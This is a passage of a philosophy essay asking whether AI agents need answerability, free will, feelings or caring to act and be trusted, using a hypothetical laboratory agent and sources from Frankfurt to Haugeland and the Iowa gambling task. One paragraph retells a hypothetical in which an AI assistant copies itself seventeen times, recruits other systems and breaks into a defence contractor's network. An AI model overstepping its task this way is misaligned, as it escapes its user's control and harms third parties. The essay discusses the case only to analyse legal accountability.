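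Frankfurt thought that the difference between a spider walking and having its legs pulled is exactly the same as the difference between a woman raising her arm and someone else lifting it. Spiders can't deliberate or explain themselves, so those abilities can't explain the difference in the spider's case. If the difference is the same in people, those abilities can't explain it there either. The argument works equally well against the view that agency requires answerability, because a spider walks even though nobody can ask it for its reasons.

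Symons and Abumusab's example of infants supports the same point. Parents ask an eighteen-month-old why she pushed a biscuit into the DVD player even though they can't yet expect much of an answer, and the question makes sense only because she has already done something.

One objection to Frankfurt is that spiders may have intentions. The lecture slides *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* raise this objection, citing research on spider cognition. If spiders do have intentions, Frankfurt's example no longer refutes the theory he was attacking, that an intention is what makes a movement an action. But the example still counts against a requirement of answerability, because having intentions wouldn't make a spider any better able to justify them.

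### Is the spider's agency a lesser kind?

A follower of Sellars will probably reply that the spider acts only in a reduced sense. The encyclopedia calls the spider's walk a "low-level" type of doing, and Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) distinguish basic agency from autonomous and moral agency. On this view, full agency includes answerability, and spiders and toddlers have something less.

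If this reply only reserves a word for the higher kind of agency, there is little to argue about. We can call the toddler's kind "basic agency", and the reply gives no reason to think a laboratory needs anything more from the system that tests its vials.

The reply is more interesting if it means that human action is fundamentally different, so that a woman walking across a room and a spider walking across a table have only the word "action" in common. That would deny Frankfurt's assumption that the contrast is the same in both cases. The doctoral thesis *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* gives a reason to doubt this version of the reply. If a person's desires and beliefs cause her arm to rise, we still have to explain why this counts as her raising it rather than as just another event inside her. Adding more elaborate mental states, such as long-term plans or reflection on her own motives,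 doesn't help if they are simply further causes. According to the thesis, these higher abilities presuppose a more basic power to start and control one's own movements.

A secretary typing a letter can say why she is writing it and why she chose a certain phrase, but she has no reason to offer for the path her left ring finger took to the letter S. She still guided that movement, whereas she would not have guided it if someone had jogged her elbow. The difference between guiding a movement and undergoing it therefore applies even to movements she could not justify.

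I think this seriously weakens the claim that all agents must be answerable for what they do, though some particular acts do require answerability. A being that could never answer for anything, such as a spider, can still cross a table, but it can't promise, testify or vouch for a result, because those acts involve giving others a claim on you.

Formosa and colleagues argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives and can't authentically shape how they engage with the world. Their argument does not rest on whether anyone can hold the systems responsible, and they do not rule out that future systems will be different. Their description of current systems fits a chess program better than an agent that reads its task in ordinary English and decides which tests to run.

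### Control and knowledge

Even if an agent need not be responsible, it matters whether an AI system could be, because the trust claim is much weaker if it could. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, sets out the standard conditions. An agent is responsible for an action if it controls what it does and is aware of the relevant consequences. A nurse lacks control if someone jolts her arm as she gives an injection. If she instead injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle, she has control but doesn't know what she is doing, and we excuse her too, unless she ought to have noticed. For *moral* agency, Gudmunsen adds that the agent must be able to respond adequately to moral reasons.

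The laboratory agent clearly lacks control when the robot arm leaks into the wrong vial. It is less clear whether it lacks control when the arm works and the agent simply picks a bad test. The agent can probably state that a false report of lead might close a village well. But if that information doesn't affect how carefully it tests, it is doubtful that the agent is aware of the consequence in the way responsibility requires.

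List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that the fact that a program's code and inputs determine what it does does not rule out control. He defines free will as three capacities: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. Unlike a sleepwalker, a competent adult signing a contract normally has all three. List proposes to test machines for the same three capacities.

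*Intentional agency* means pursuing goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. On List's minimal definitions, a belief represents how things are, and a desire represents a state to bring about or ranks several such states. Like Dennett, List asks whether we explain a system well by treating it as an agent, but he takes this as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett takes it as the definition. In the same way, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. List regards whether language models have beliefs as largely an empirical question, and he cites work that found units inside such models that track where places are and when events happened.

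*Alternative possibilities* are harder to reconcile with a deterministic program. List's solution depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose the laboratory agent has seen a white solid form and wants to know whether it is a silver or a lead compound. It can add ammonia, which dissolves the silver compound, or heat the vial, which dissolves the lead compound. Many exact patterns of numbers in the computer's memory fit this description, and some lead inevitably to adding ammonia while others lead inevitably to heating the vial. Only one next step is possible given the exact pattern, but both are possible given only what the agent has seen, wants and can do. List holds that the second level is the one that matters for choice, because we explain what agents do at that level.

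Someone who thinks that a free choice must be open in every respect will object that leaving details out of a description doesn't open up the future, and that a tossed coin is also unpredictable if we ignore the exact force of the thumb. List can answer that the coin isn't an agent and has no intentions that control how it lands. He can also answer that human brains may be deterministic, in which case people are in the same position as the machine. I think the second answer is better. It doesn't prove that the agent is free, but it shows that determinism gives no special reason to deny freedom to computers.

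*Causal control* requires that the agent's intention make the difference to what it does. List gives a two-part test for this. Suppose I raise my arm to vote "yes" in a committee. My intention makes the difference if I would not have raised my arm without it, and would still have raised my arm with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. A chemist could run this test on the laboratory agent. If she tells it to look for copper instead, it should stop using tests that only separate silver from lead. If she rewords the instruction but keeps the aim, it should choose the same tests. Ward observes that language models may react to irrelevant features of a prompt, which suggests that some would fail the second part.

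### What the free-will argument grants to today's systems

List says that we have good reasons to view many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, but he leaves open whether any current system has free will. He mentions that Frank Martela goes further and attributes "functional free will" to agents that use language models. Most systems wait for a prompt, but List doesn't count this against their agency. He compares them to hibernating animals, which are agents when awake. He also expects free will to come in degrees, with some systems having a narrower range of choices or less control over them.

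List denies that thermostats and chess computers have free will, because he thinks we can explain them just as well without mentioning choice. A chess computer, for example, turns each position into the next by a fixed rule. This is the least convincing part of his argument. To state the rule, we normally have to say that the computer picks the move with the highest score, which sounds like a choice again, as List concedes in a footnote. In principle, we could also describe a language model as a fixed rule if the settings that add randomness were switched off. The two cases differ because nobody could use the language model's rule to explain anything. But that is a difference in complexity, and it would be strange for a chess program to gain free will merely by becoming too complicated for us to follow.

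List doesn't think free will is enough for moral responsibility. Great apes plausibly have his three capacities for free will, but nobody holds them morally responsible. Moral responsibility also requires moral cognition, the ability to grasp moral considerations, which he thinks non-human animals largely lack. He suggests that AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for moral responsibility. Consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will as he defines it.

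### Designed to do it

Many people feel that a machine can't be responsible because someone made it the way it is. Philosophers develop this idea using "design cases". Suppose a scientist assembles a woman from scratch, choosing her values and temperament so that she will rob a certain bank thirty years later. She thinks it over, decides that she wants the money and robs the bank. Nobody forces her, yet it seems unfair to blame her, since she is carrying out the scientist's plan. An AI company that shapes a model's behaviour through training may look much like the scientist.

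Philosophers have given several replies to design cases, and none of them rules out designed agents that are responsible. Some say that only the woman's present abilities matter. On this view, if she can weigh reasons and would have responded to better ones, both she and the scientist are to blame. By the same standard, an AI system made by a company could be responsible, but only if it had these abilities.

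Others say that only certain kinds of history undermine responsibility. Perhaps the woman isn't responsible because she never had a chance to examine the values the scientist gave her, or to get rid of them. In that case, a designed agent could be responsible if its makers left it room to revise its values. This condition would be hard for the laboratory agent to meet, because its underlying model may stay the same from one vial to the next and its developer can replace it overnight.

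A third possibility is that we excuse the woman because the scientist intended that very robbery. The company behind the laboratory agent didn't intend it to report lead in vial 12, and probably didn't foresee that it would. If so, the comparison holds best for a system that someone told to do a particular harmful thing, and much less well for unforeseen mistakes. Whether an AI system's goals belong to it or to its makers is a separate question.

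Gudmunsen is more pessimistic about design than these replies require. He argues that a machine could in principle respond to moral reasons, but that the one he describes would defer to people for its moral verdicts and so wouldn't be responsible for them. He thinks designed systems generally lack autonomy, though he makes exceptions for some special kinds of design. He thinks the most promising way to make a responsible machine is to let artificial organisms evolve, much as human morality did. I am not sure that this helps. If the problem with design is that the agent doesn't choose its values, evolution doesn't solve it, because an evolved organism doesn't choose its values either.

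### No feeling, no values

A second objection is that responsibility requires sentience, the capacity to feel. Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences. Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms are functionally similar to a zombie version of a moral agent, and that they can be neither autonomous nor accountable, mainly because they feel nothing.

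Véliz gives two connected reasons. The first is that one has to know from experience what pain is like to understand what it means to inflict it. The second is that beings that can't feel can't value anything, and beings that value nothing can't act for moral reasons. On her view, a program doesn't value anything just because it contains a list of "values" with a numerical weight for each.

The first reason is the weaker one, because people born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that burning someone is cruel. Véliz could fairly reply that they know fear or grief and can work out the rest from there, whereas an algorithm would have nothing to start from. But her argument would then depend on the broader claim that a being without any feelings has no values, rather than on knowledge of pain.

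Gudmunsen replies to arguments of this kind with an "Epistemic Challenge". He argues that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency, because people are good at telling who is a moral agent even though they can't know whether anyone else is conscious. He considers the objections that we do know other people are conscious and that a concept can have a condition that is very hard to check. In response, he restricts the challenge to non-humans, whose consciousness is uncertain.

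This challenge shows that Véliz's condition would be difficult to apply to an AI system, but it doesn't show that the condition is false. People could pick out water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was made of hydrogen and oxygen, and they might pick out moral agents in the same way, by signs that usually accompany consciousness. The restriction to non-humans weakens the challenge further, since it is far from agreed that we have ever correctly identified a non-human moral agent.

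But Véliz's argument concerns only moral reasons, and most of what the laboratory agent has to answer for is not moral. To see why "lead" is the wrong answer, the agent needs to understand solubility, and a memory of toothache seems unlikely to help with that. If the agent should also have been more careful because people drink the water, that is a moral reason, and Véliz's argument applies. So an agent could be answerable for its chemistry but not for its negligence. This division is less clear for those who think that valuing the truth is part of doing chemistry.

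### Nothing to punish

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) raised a third objection, about autonomous weapons. Suppose such a weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Someone ought to be responsible, but the programmers couldn't have predicted it and the commander didn't order it, which leaves the machine. Sparrow argued that to hold someone responsible we must be able to punish them, that punishment has to make them suffer in some way, and that a machine can't suffer. He concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed, so using such weapons would be wrong.

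The legal proposal in *How to Count AIs* would let the law penalize an AI system without making it suffer. If the law responds to harmful behaviour by making an agent's goals harder to reach, a competent agent will avoid that behaviour, even if it feels nothing. *How to Count AIs* compares AI agents to employees. If a shop worker went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse for the law to penalize only the shop, which often couldn't have foreseen or prevented it. The worker knows what he is planning and can easily prevent it.

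But a court needs to know which system to penalize, since fining the wrong one would deter nobody. That can be hard because AI systems can copy themselves, merge and vanish. *How to Count AIs* gives the example of a person who lets an AI assistant improve a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and enlists other companies' systems, and one of them breaks into a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the systems involved no longer exist.

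As a solution, *How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own but AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every action it took would carry a secure digital certificate, so that a court could trace the action to the company and its human owners. The A-corp would hold money and computing power, which nearly any goal requires. The systems in charge would therefore want to keep control away from systems with different aims, and to avoid losing the money in a lawsuit. The paper predicts that companies that failed at this would eventually go out of business, and that those that remained would have coherent goals.

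If a laboratory agent ran such a company and falsely reported lead, it might have to pay a fine out of the budget it needed for its next thousand vials. That threat would deter the agent only if it cared about completing those vials, at least in the sense of persistently pursuing that goal. A system that aimed only to finish the current rack would have no reason to avoid a fine that arrived in six months. The threat therefore works only on systems that already pursue long-term goals competently, so it is implausible that being open to sanctions is what makes them agents.

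Sparrow could say that taking money from a machine's account isn't punishment. The victims' families may want the guilty party to suffer, or at least to understand what it did, and an A-corp offers them compensation instead. I think he would be right about that, but courts already fine ordinary companies, which have no feelings either. Kendy Hess, whose work List discusses, argues that companies act freely and are morally responsible. Compensation and deterrence don't require the guilty party to suffer. A fine won't produce remorse, but many human defendants don't show any either.

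### A source of moral action

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders try to avoid the dispute in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) by separating moral agency from responsibility. As List reports, they hold that something can be a moral agent without free will or mental states. Their candidates are systems that interact with their surroundings, adapt, and have some independence. These systems count as agents only relative to a chosen level of description. Such a system can be the source of a morally good or bad action even if it makes no sense to praise or blame it.

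A search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost child has done something good by its own efforts, but we don't think it had a duty to search or would have been guilty if it had stayed in its kennel. Similarly, a program that wrongly denies people medical treatment could be the source of a serious wrong without being responsible for it. Its operators can switch it off or correct it before deciding whether it is to blame.

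One worry is that "moral agent" now covers too much, since a flood also does harm that people have reason to prevent. Floridi and Sanders can exclude the flood because it doesn't adapt to what it encounters, but a critic will reply that adapting isn't a moral achievement. Much of this is a dispute about the word "moral". Floridi and Sanders are still useful in showing that we can trace a harm to a system, and do something about the system, before we settle who is responsible. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) goes further and treats responsibility as a role that people and artificial agents share within a larger organisation. In the laboratory, the agent might flag doubtful results and the chemist might check them. That is a sensible division of labour, but when a false report gets through, someone will still have to pay for the consequences, such as supplying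 bottled water.

### Which claims do these arguments support?

The arguments concern different senses of responsibility, and few of them bear on all three of the claims about what AI systems lack.

| Argument | Sense of responsibility | Bearing on the three claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sellars and Brandom on commitment | Answerability | Supports the conceptual claim for judging and asserting, not for agency in general |
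| Frankfurt's spider | Answerability and accountability | Counts against the conceptual claim |
| List on free will | Attributability, and the control that accountability presupposes | Supports none of them, but weakens the view that no machine could be responsible |
| Design cases | Attributability and accountability | Support none of them directly; they concern whether to blame the maker |
| Véliz on sentience | Answerability for moral reasons, and accountability | Supports the trust claim where decisions are moral ones |
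| Sparrow on punishment | Accountability | Supports the trust claim for lethal weapons |
| *How to Count AIs* on legal identity | Accountability, without suffering or blame | Weakens the trust claim by offering a substitute for punishment |
| Floridi and Sanders on moral action | None of the three | Counts against the conceptual claim |

Frankfurt's spider does not show that agency is possible without attributability, because the spider's walk expresses the spider's own aim, at least in the modest sense that it is trying to get somewhere. Perhaps everything that acts is responsible in this minimal way. If so, the conceptual claim is true of attributability, but we can still count the laboratory agent as an agent unless its aims belong entirely to somebody else.

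The trust claim has the most support, but it depends heavily on what is at stake and who else can be held responsible for the outcome. Sparrow's argument is powerful because he describes a killing for which no human can fairly be blamed. In contrast, a laboratory that checks a sample of its agent's results and agrees to take responsibility for all of them can fairly be blamed for errors. Relying on the agent may still be unwise, but the reason would be its error rate or the quality of the checks.

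Almost nothing here supports the performance claim. Sellars comes closest by requiring that an observer know when her own reports are reliable. A laboratory could test this by putting the agent under a yellow lamp, giving it a vial in which a white solid forms, and seeing whether it reports lead or asks for better light.

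## Must an agent care how things turn out?

The best-known argument that machines need to care is about reading rather than acting. In his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language", John Haugeland argued that the deepest reason computers had so much trouble with ordinary English was that nothing mattered to them. This sounds like a version of the performance claim, because on his view a machine that doesn't care will fail at something people do every day.

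### The rat and the snake

Haugeland held that only someone with a sense of herself, which is important to her and can be awkwardly compromised, understands embarrassment. He used a story about a friend whose white rat usually followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled it out, and the passers-by applauded. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on his essay, explains that German has several words for "sheepish", which suggest being simple, stupid or bashful, and that a translator can choose correctly only by seeing that the woman was embarrassed.

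He also used one of Aesop's fables. A farmer's son steps on a snake, which bites and kills him. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake takes revenge on his animals. The farmer then brings the snake sweetmeats and suggests they be friends, since they are even. The snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his son and it will never forget its tail. A reader who saw only two losses that cancel out would think the farmer's offer sensible.

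These stories illustrate the last of four ways in which Haugeland thought understanding depends on more than the words on the page. We interpret each action as part of a pattern, as when a chess move makes sense only in light of earlier moves. We use common sense to work out that "it" means the raincoat in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." We keep track of a whole situation, as readers of detective stories do when a detail from the first chapter turns out to matter. The last way, which he called existential holism, is that we care about who we are.

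Haugeland didn't think engineers could begin with everyday conversation and leave literature until later, because everyday conversation is also full of pride, guilt and embarrassment. But *Haugeland's understanding* quotes the few exceptions he allowed: playing chess, making airline reservations and analysing mass spectra. The last is close to what Google DeepMind's molecule-identifying agent does, and the laboratory agent's work with vials is similarly narrow. So even Haugeland's argument gives no reason to expect an uncaring machine to be bad at routine chemical analysis.

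### What Heidegger meant by care

Haugeland's idea of caring came from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger’s Bots* (2023) explains it with Heidegger's example of a hammer. A shoemaker knows a hammer mainly by using it to attach soles to shoes that somebody will wear. He could describe its weight and shape, but Heidegger thought this kind of knowledge was secondary. The hammer makes sense to him as part of his work, which makes sense as part of the life he is trying to lead.

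Heidegger called the structure of such a life "care". He meant that a person's own life is an issue for her, so that she always has to go on being someone or other, not that she feels affection or worry. Rousse (2016), in *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*, borrows an example that contrasts getting tenure with being a teacher. Once a lecturer gets tenure, she can forget about it, but she is never finished being a teacher as long as she sees herself as one. She starts from things that already matter to her, such as her subject and her students, and acts now for the sake of what she is trying to be.

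Of the four ordinary senses of caring, this is closest to having a stake, but the stake is in who one is. *Haugeland's understanding* stresses that the "death" Heidegger wrote about is the collapse of a way of life, not the death of the body. This might happen to a biologist whose whole field turned out to rest on a mistake. A chess program that ranks positions doesn't care in this sense, even if it plays very well. Heidegger wouldn't even have called it indifferent, since he thought mere things can be neither indifferent to their own existence nor concerned about it.

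### Added on, or all the way through?

*Haugeland's understanding* revived the argument in 2025 and applied it to language models. It distinguished two views of how caring is related to intelligence. On an additive view, people and machines can share the same abilities, such as parsing sentences and recalling facts, and people also care. If so, engineers might reach human understanding by making models larger, connecting more modules, or adding a sense of self at the end. On a transformative view, caring changes all the other abilities. The article takes this contrast from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who argues that being rational changes perception itself, rather than adding reasoning to the kind of perception other animals have.

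When a baby girl cries at night, her father and a baby monitor both respond. An additive theorist would say that both detect the cry and that the father also worries. A transformative theorist would say that the father hears his daughter needing him, and that taking away his worry would not leave the kind of detection the monitor does.

According to *Haugeland's understanding*, a language model produces sentences similar to a person's through a different ability, not through another form of the human ability to read. The paper discusses the natural reply that both could be forms of one ability, just as birds and aeroplanes both fly although only birds flap their wings, but denies that this comparison works for reading.

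Even if that is true, a system that doesn't care may still perform well, just as an aeroplane still gets its passengers to Lisbon. The transformative view would support the performance claim if it identified something that only a reader who cares could do. *Haugeland's understanding* identifies no such thing, and it grants that recent progress shows no sign of limits in principle on what models can output. It does connect models' indifference with harm, citing a lawsuit in which a mother blames a chatbot for her son's suicide. Such a case is a reason for caution about letting vulnerable people rely on chatbots, but it wouldn't show that the harm came from a lack of caring rather than a lack of safeguards.

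Followers of Haugeland also disagree about whether machines could ever care. In 1979 he wrote that machines lacked personality "at present", but in a 2006 interview he was confident that computing machines could never take responsibility for what they value and do. A more hopeful article in Epoché Magazine suggests that people might gradually select for models that respond to what is at stake, much as breeders select for traits in animals. But breeders select for traits they can observe, and on the transformative view a model could behave perfectly and still not care, so nobody would know whether the selection had produced a model that cares.

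### What fluent machines do to the argument

Haugeland wrote his essay to explain a failure in AI that was obvious at the time. In the 2006 interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Pagondiotis and Haugeland discuss the sentence "The box was in the pen." A translator knows that a box is too big for a fountain pen, so the pen must be a playpen. If the previous sentence was about missing microfilm, though, it might be a very small box in a fountain pen. A program could store the sizes of boxes and pens, but it couldn't work out that size was the relevant fact. Haugeland said that a generation of work on this problem had produced dismal results.

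Language models can now do this kind of thing. *Haugeland's understanding* reports that ChatGPT correctly said that the raincoat was wet, and explained that a wet bathtub would be an odd reason for leaving a coat in it. It adds that researchers who had promoted the Winograd Schema Challenge, a well-known test of such sentences, concede that models have beaten it. Haugeland's own test was whether a system could answer the questions about a text that a competent reader could. It would be surprising if a current model failed that test on the story of the rat, or chose the German word for "stupid".

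Haugeland's argument has done badly as a prediction about performance. His defenders could rescue it by saying that language models must care after all, but they generally don't want to. *Haugeland’s understanding* instead gives up the prediction and keeps the conceptual claim that only a being that cares can read, so models don't read.

Others say that the models rely on the results of human caring. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that language models get the world "on a silver platter" in the form of human writing. People who have felt embarrassment have written millions of sentences about it, and a model can learn from these how embarrassed people talk and act. Mitchell thinks that AI still can't reliably handle what its training didn't cover. She compares this with a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum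 of everything in the world, opens a door labelled "Everything Else", and finds himself outdoors.

We can test this reply. If caring is what allows people to cope with situations that nobody has written about, uncaring systems should do much worse as situations become less familiar. The evidence so far is not very favourable to this reply. Mitchell herself mentions that AI systems have won gold medals in mathematics competitions, whose problems are supposed to be new. Where models do fail on unfamiliar material, someone would still have to show that caring would have helped and that more varied training wouldn't have.

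*AI's Indifferent Intelligence*, a 2026 essay by a former student of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who also taught Haugeland, grants that today's systems can do astonishing things. It says they are extremely good at finding out how to reach a goal but can't ask why the goal is worth reaching. For example, the laboratory agent can find the lead in a vial but can't wonder whether the laboratory should be testing wells. That may be a real limit, but many human employees don't choose their goals either, and we don't usually think them incompetent for it.

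### Reckoning and judgment

In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the Canadian philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning from judgment to explain more exactly what clever but uncaring systems lack. Reckoning is the calculating that computers do well, and he included in it the work of both neural networks and older, rule-based programs. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the summary of a talk, he describes judgment as deliberate, dispassionate thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. "Dispassionate" here means fair-minded, and Mitchell explains that he thought a fair-minded person still has to care about the world.

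*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer 2022) quotes at length one of Cantwell Smith's examples, about a USB stick. You tell a computer to copy a file to the stick in the slot. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps your stick for another, and the computer copies the file to that one. Cantwell Smith objects that the computer can't tell the difference between your stick and whatever happens to be in the slot, so it can't treat this as a mistake. A system with judgment would know that it was dealing with a particular thing, revise its picture of that thing to fit the world, and care whether the picture was right.

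Suppose someone swaps vial 12 for another while the laboratory agent's robot arm is fetching a reagent. The agent tests the new vial and reports finding lead. We could give the agent a camera and put a code on each vial so that it would notice the swap. Cantwell Smith could say that it would then be tracking only "whatever has this code on it", and that the trickster could forge the code. But a good forgery would fool a chemist too. The chemist differs from the agent because, when she learns of the swap, she realizes that her report was about the wrong vial, withdraws it, and goes to find the right one.

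The agent could do all this as well. Cantwell Smith would still ask whether the difference between right and wrong mattered *to it*, but if it did everything the chemist did, the answer would not affect the laboratory's work. Caring would make a practical difference only if it explained why a system took such steps without being told to. This seems to me the most promising form of the performance claim. A chemist who cares about getting the right answer doesn't need separate rules for swapped vials, dirty pipettes and mislabelled racks, because she looks out for anything that might make her wrong. A machine with a separate rule for each would have no way to handle a problem its rules didn't cover.

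But the caring needed here may be quite modest. A system that persistently pursued accurate reports, and changed its methods whenever it found that they threatened accuracy, would also look out for dirty pipettes. This is caring in the second of the four senses, and the example doesn't require feelings or a stake in who one is. If "caring" means only ranking outcomes and persistently pursuing the preferred ones, the performance claim is plausible, and for agents it is nearly true by definition, but Haugeland and Cantwell Smith meant something much stronger.

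Caring about the truth may not be enough to reach it, either. In *Giving a Damn*, a review of a book of essays on Haugeland, Pedersen describes an objection by Bennett Helm. Someone might commit himself wholeheartedly to his own new rules for chess and then insist that he never makes an illegal move by those rules. Helm argues that we must also commit to being answerable to one another, so that nobody can escape criticism by announcing private standards. But if criticism from others helps people reach the truth, a laboratory can subject an uncaring agent to it by checking its results.

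Keer, though sympathetic, couldn't tell how much of Cantwell Smith's account describes a specific mechanism and how much is a sketch for a future theory to fill in. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* identifies a related gap in the account, which gives no clear way to separate tasks that need judgment from those that need only reckoning. Without one, defenders of the performance claim could dismiss any AI success by saying the task needed only reckoning.

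Cantwell Smith mainly feared that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that require judgment. This trust claim can be reasonable even when the systems have good records. For example, a bank might not want to let a program decide who loses a home if the program ignores the purpose of its rules.

### Being invested in something

Harry Frankfurt, who gave the example of the spider, also developed an influential account of caring. In *The importance of what we care about* (1982), he argues that a person who cares about something is invested in it, so that she loses when it suffers and gains when it does well. For example, a woman who cares about an old pear tree in her garden waters it in dry weather and wraps it against frost, and if a storm splits its trunk, she feels it as a blow to herself. Her neighbour merely wants a pear to eat. If the shop has none, he buys an apple and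 loses nothing that matters to him.

As Rousse explains, Frankfurt thought that someone could want something for just a moment but could not care about it without looking ahead. To care about the tree, the gardener must see herself looking after it in the future. Caring in this sense consists mostly of what she is prepared to do, though it also leaves her open to being hurt. Frankfurt thought that people who cared about nothing would be bored and passive, and that their lives would lack coherence.

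Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, says we can care about things because we can step back from our desires and accept or reject them. A father who loves his son might suddenly feel an urge to kill him, and reject it in horror. Frankfurt says the father then has no reason at all to kill his son, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. In his view, a desire gives someone a goal only if they accept the desire as their own. He thought other animals and small children couldn't accept or reject their desires in this way, and that animals therefore couldn't make decisions.

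Frankfurt immediately qualifies this apparent argument that agents must care. When he tries to swat an insect, it flies somewhere harder to reach and keeps adjusting its escape as circumstances change. He says it behaves intelligently even though it doesn't reason. So the insect is an agent in the broad sense. Frankfurt used "goal" more strictly, so he would probably have described the case differently, but he would have agreed that the escape was the insect's own doing.

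The laboratory agent could have much of the practical side of what Frankfurt called caring. It could keep working towards accurate results for months and organise its other activities around them. It is much less clear that the agent would lose anything if the results were wrong. Some philosophers think that only a living body can gain or lose in this way, but that is a separate argument.

### The bored technician and the person with psychopathy

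Suppose a technician has identified ions for twenty years and no longer has any interest in them. She thinks about her holiday while she works, and she would be mildly pleased if the laboratory closed. She still identifies the ions correctly in 98 vials out of 100, so she seems to be a competent agent who doesn't care how things turn out.

A defender of Haugeland can reasonably answer that the bored worker does care about some things. She wants to be paid and doesn't want a reputation for sloppiness, and she probably took more interest when she was learning the job. Even her boredom supports this answer, because someone to whom nothing mattered couldn't find her work dull compared with a beach, so in Heidegger's sense she cares as much as anyone.

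The technician shows that someone can be very good at a task without caring about it for its own sake, though not that a being that cares about nothing could be competent. The defender then has to explain how caring about beaches makes her good at finding lead. The obvious explanation is that wages and pride got her to practise and keep her from leaving early. But engineers train AI agents by other means, and those agents don't have to be paid to work.

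Lack of interest does make people worse at some things. A bored technician may fail to notice that a solid is slightly the wrong shade of white, because people have limited attention and it drifts towards what interests them. A machine may also miss the wrong shade, but not because its attention has drifted to something more interesting.

People with psychopathy raise a different difficulty because they typically feel little guilt or concern for others, which are among the feelings Haugeland thought a reader needed. Yet some are skilled manipulators, and a swindler has to know what will embarrass his victim. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser found that offenders with psychopathy judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. Other researchers have found differences, so the question is still open. But it seems possible to follow a story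 about guilt quite well while feeling little guilt.

Here too the defender can say that the swindler cares about money, status and staying out of prison. Every human being cares about something, so human examples can't settle what would happen if an agent cared about nothing. They can show only that particular kinds of caring are unnecessary for particular tasks, which they do fairly clearly.

The swindler is a better example for the trust claim. Suppose he takes excellent care of an elderly man while the family is watching, because he wants the wages, but steals from the man once he finds his bank card. The family would have been better off with a slightly clumsier carer who loved the man. Similarly, we would want to know whether an AI system was reliable only while that suited some other aim. But making AI systems care wouldn't necessarily help. *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* quotes Blake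 Elias, who points out that machines that could really care might not care about the same things as us, or about us at all.

### Four decks of cards

The best-known evidence that people decide badly when they lack certain feelings comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle of the front of the brain. These patients often do well on intelligence tests but make disastrous decisions about money, work and relationships. In the 1990s Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues devised a card game, now called the Iowa gambling task, to study these poor decisions.

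A player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks, without being told the wins or losses in each deck. Every card in decks A and B wins $100, and every card in decks C and D wins $50, but some cards also carry a loss. In every ten cards, the losses total $1,250 in each of decks A and B, and $250 in each of decks C and D. So ten cards from A or B lose the player $250 overall, and ten from C or D earn $250.

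In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues compared ten healthy people with six patients who had damage to this region on both sides of the brain. They measured tiny changes in sweating, a sign of emotional arousal, and regularly stopped the game to ask the players what they thought was happening. The healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat more when about to reach for one, before they could say what was wrong with them. Seven of the ten eventually worked out how the game worked, but the other three also chose well. None of the patients showed the anticipatory sweating. Three of the six worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

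Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that past outcomes leave traces as bodily feelings, which steer us away from bad options, often before we have thought about them. If he is right, the patients knew what was good for them but lacked the feelings that would have made them act on it. This would support the performance claim, at least for humans.

In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the evidence about healthy players. They suspected that the original questions had been too vague to reveal what players knew, so they asked more detailed ones. Players who were choosing well could nearly always report enough about the decks to explain their choices. They reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. So there was no need to suppose that unconscious feelings had guided them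 before they knew what to do.

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) offered another explanation for the patients' poor choices. The bad decks look best at first because they pay more and their heaviest losses take a while to appear. Players have to form a preference and then reverse it, which is difficult for people with damage to this part of the brain. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer started with an advantage, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. They still had the same brain damage, so a general inability to care about future losses can't easily explain their earlier poor results.

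Later reviews added doubts. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, found the theory interesting but thought the gambling task supported it much less than its defenders supposed. Steingroever and colleagues (2013) reviewed how healthy players performed and found that many liked deck B, which has large but rare losses. If healthy people often choose a bad deck, a poor score is weak evidence that something is missing.

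### From patients to machines

Even if Damasio is right about people, his theory might not apply to machines. The patients' brains developed to use certain signals and then lost them. A machine built without those signals may do the same job in another way.

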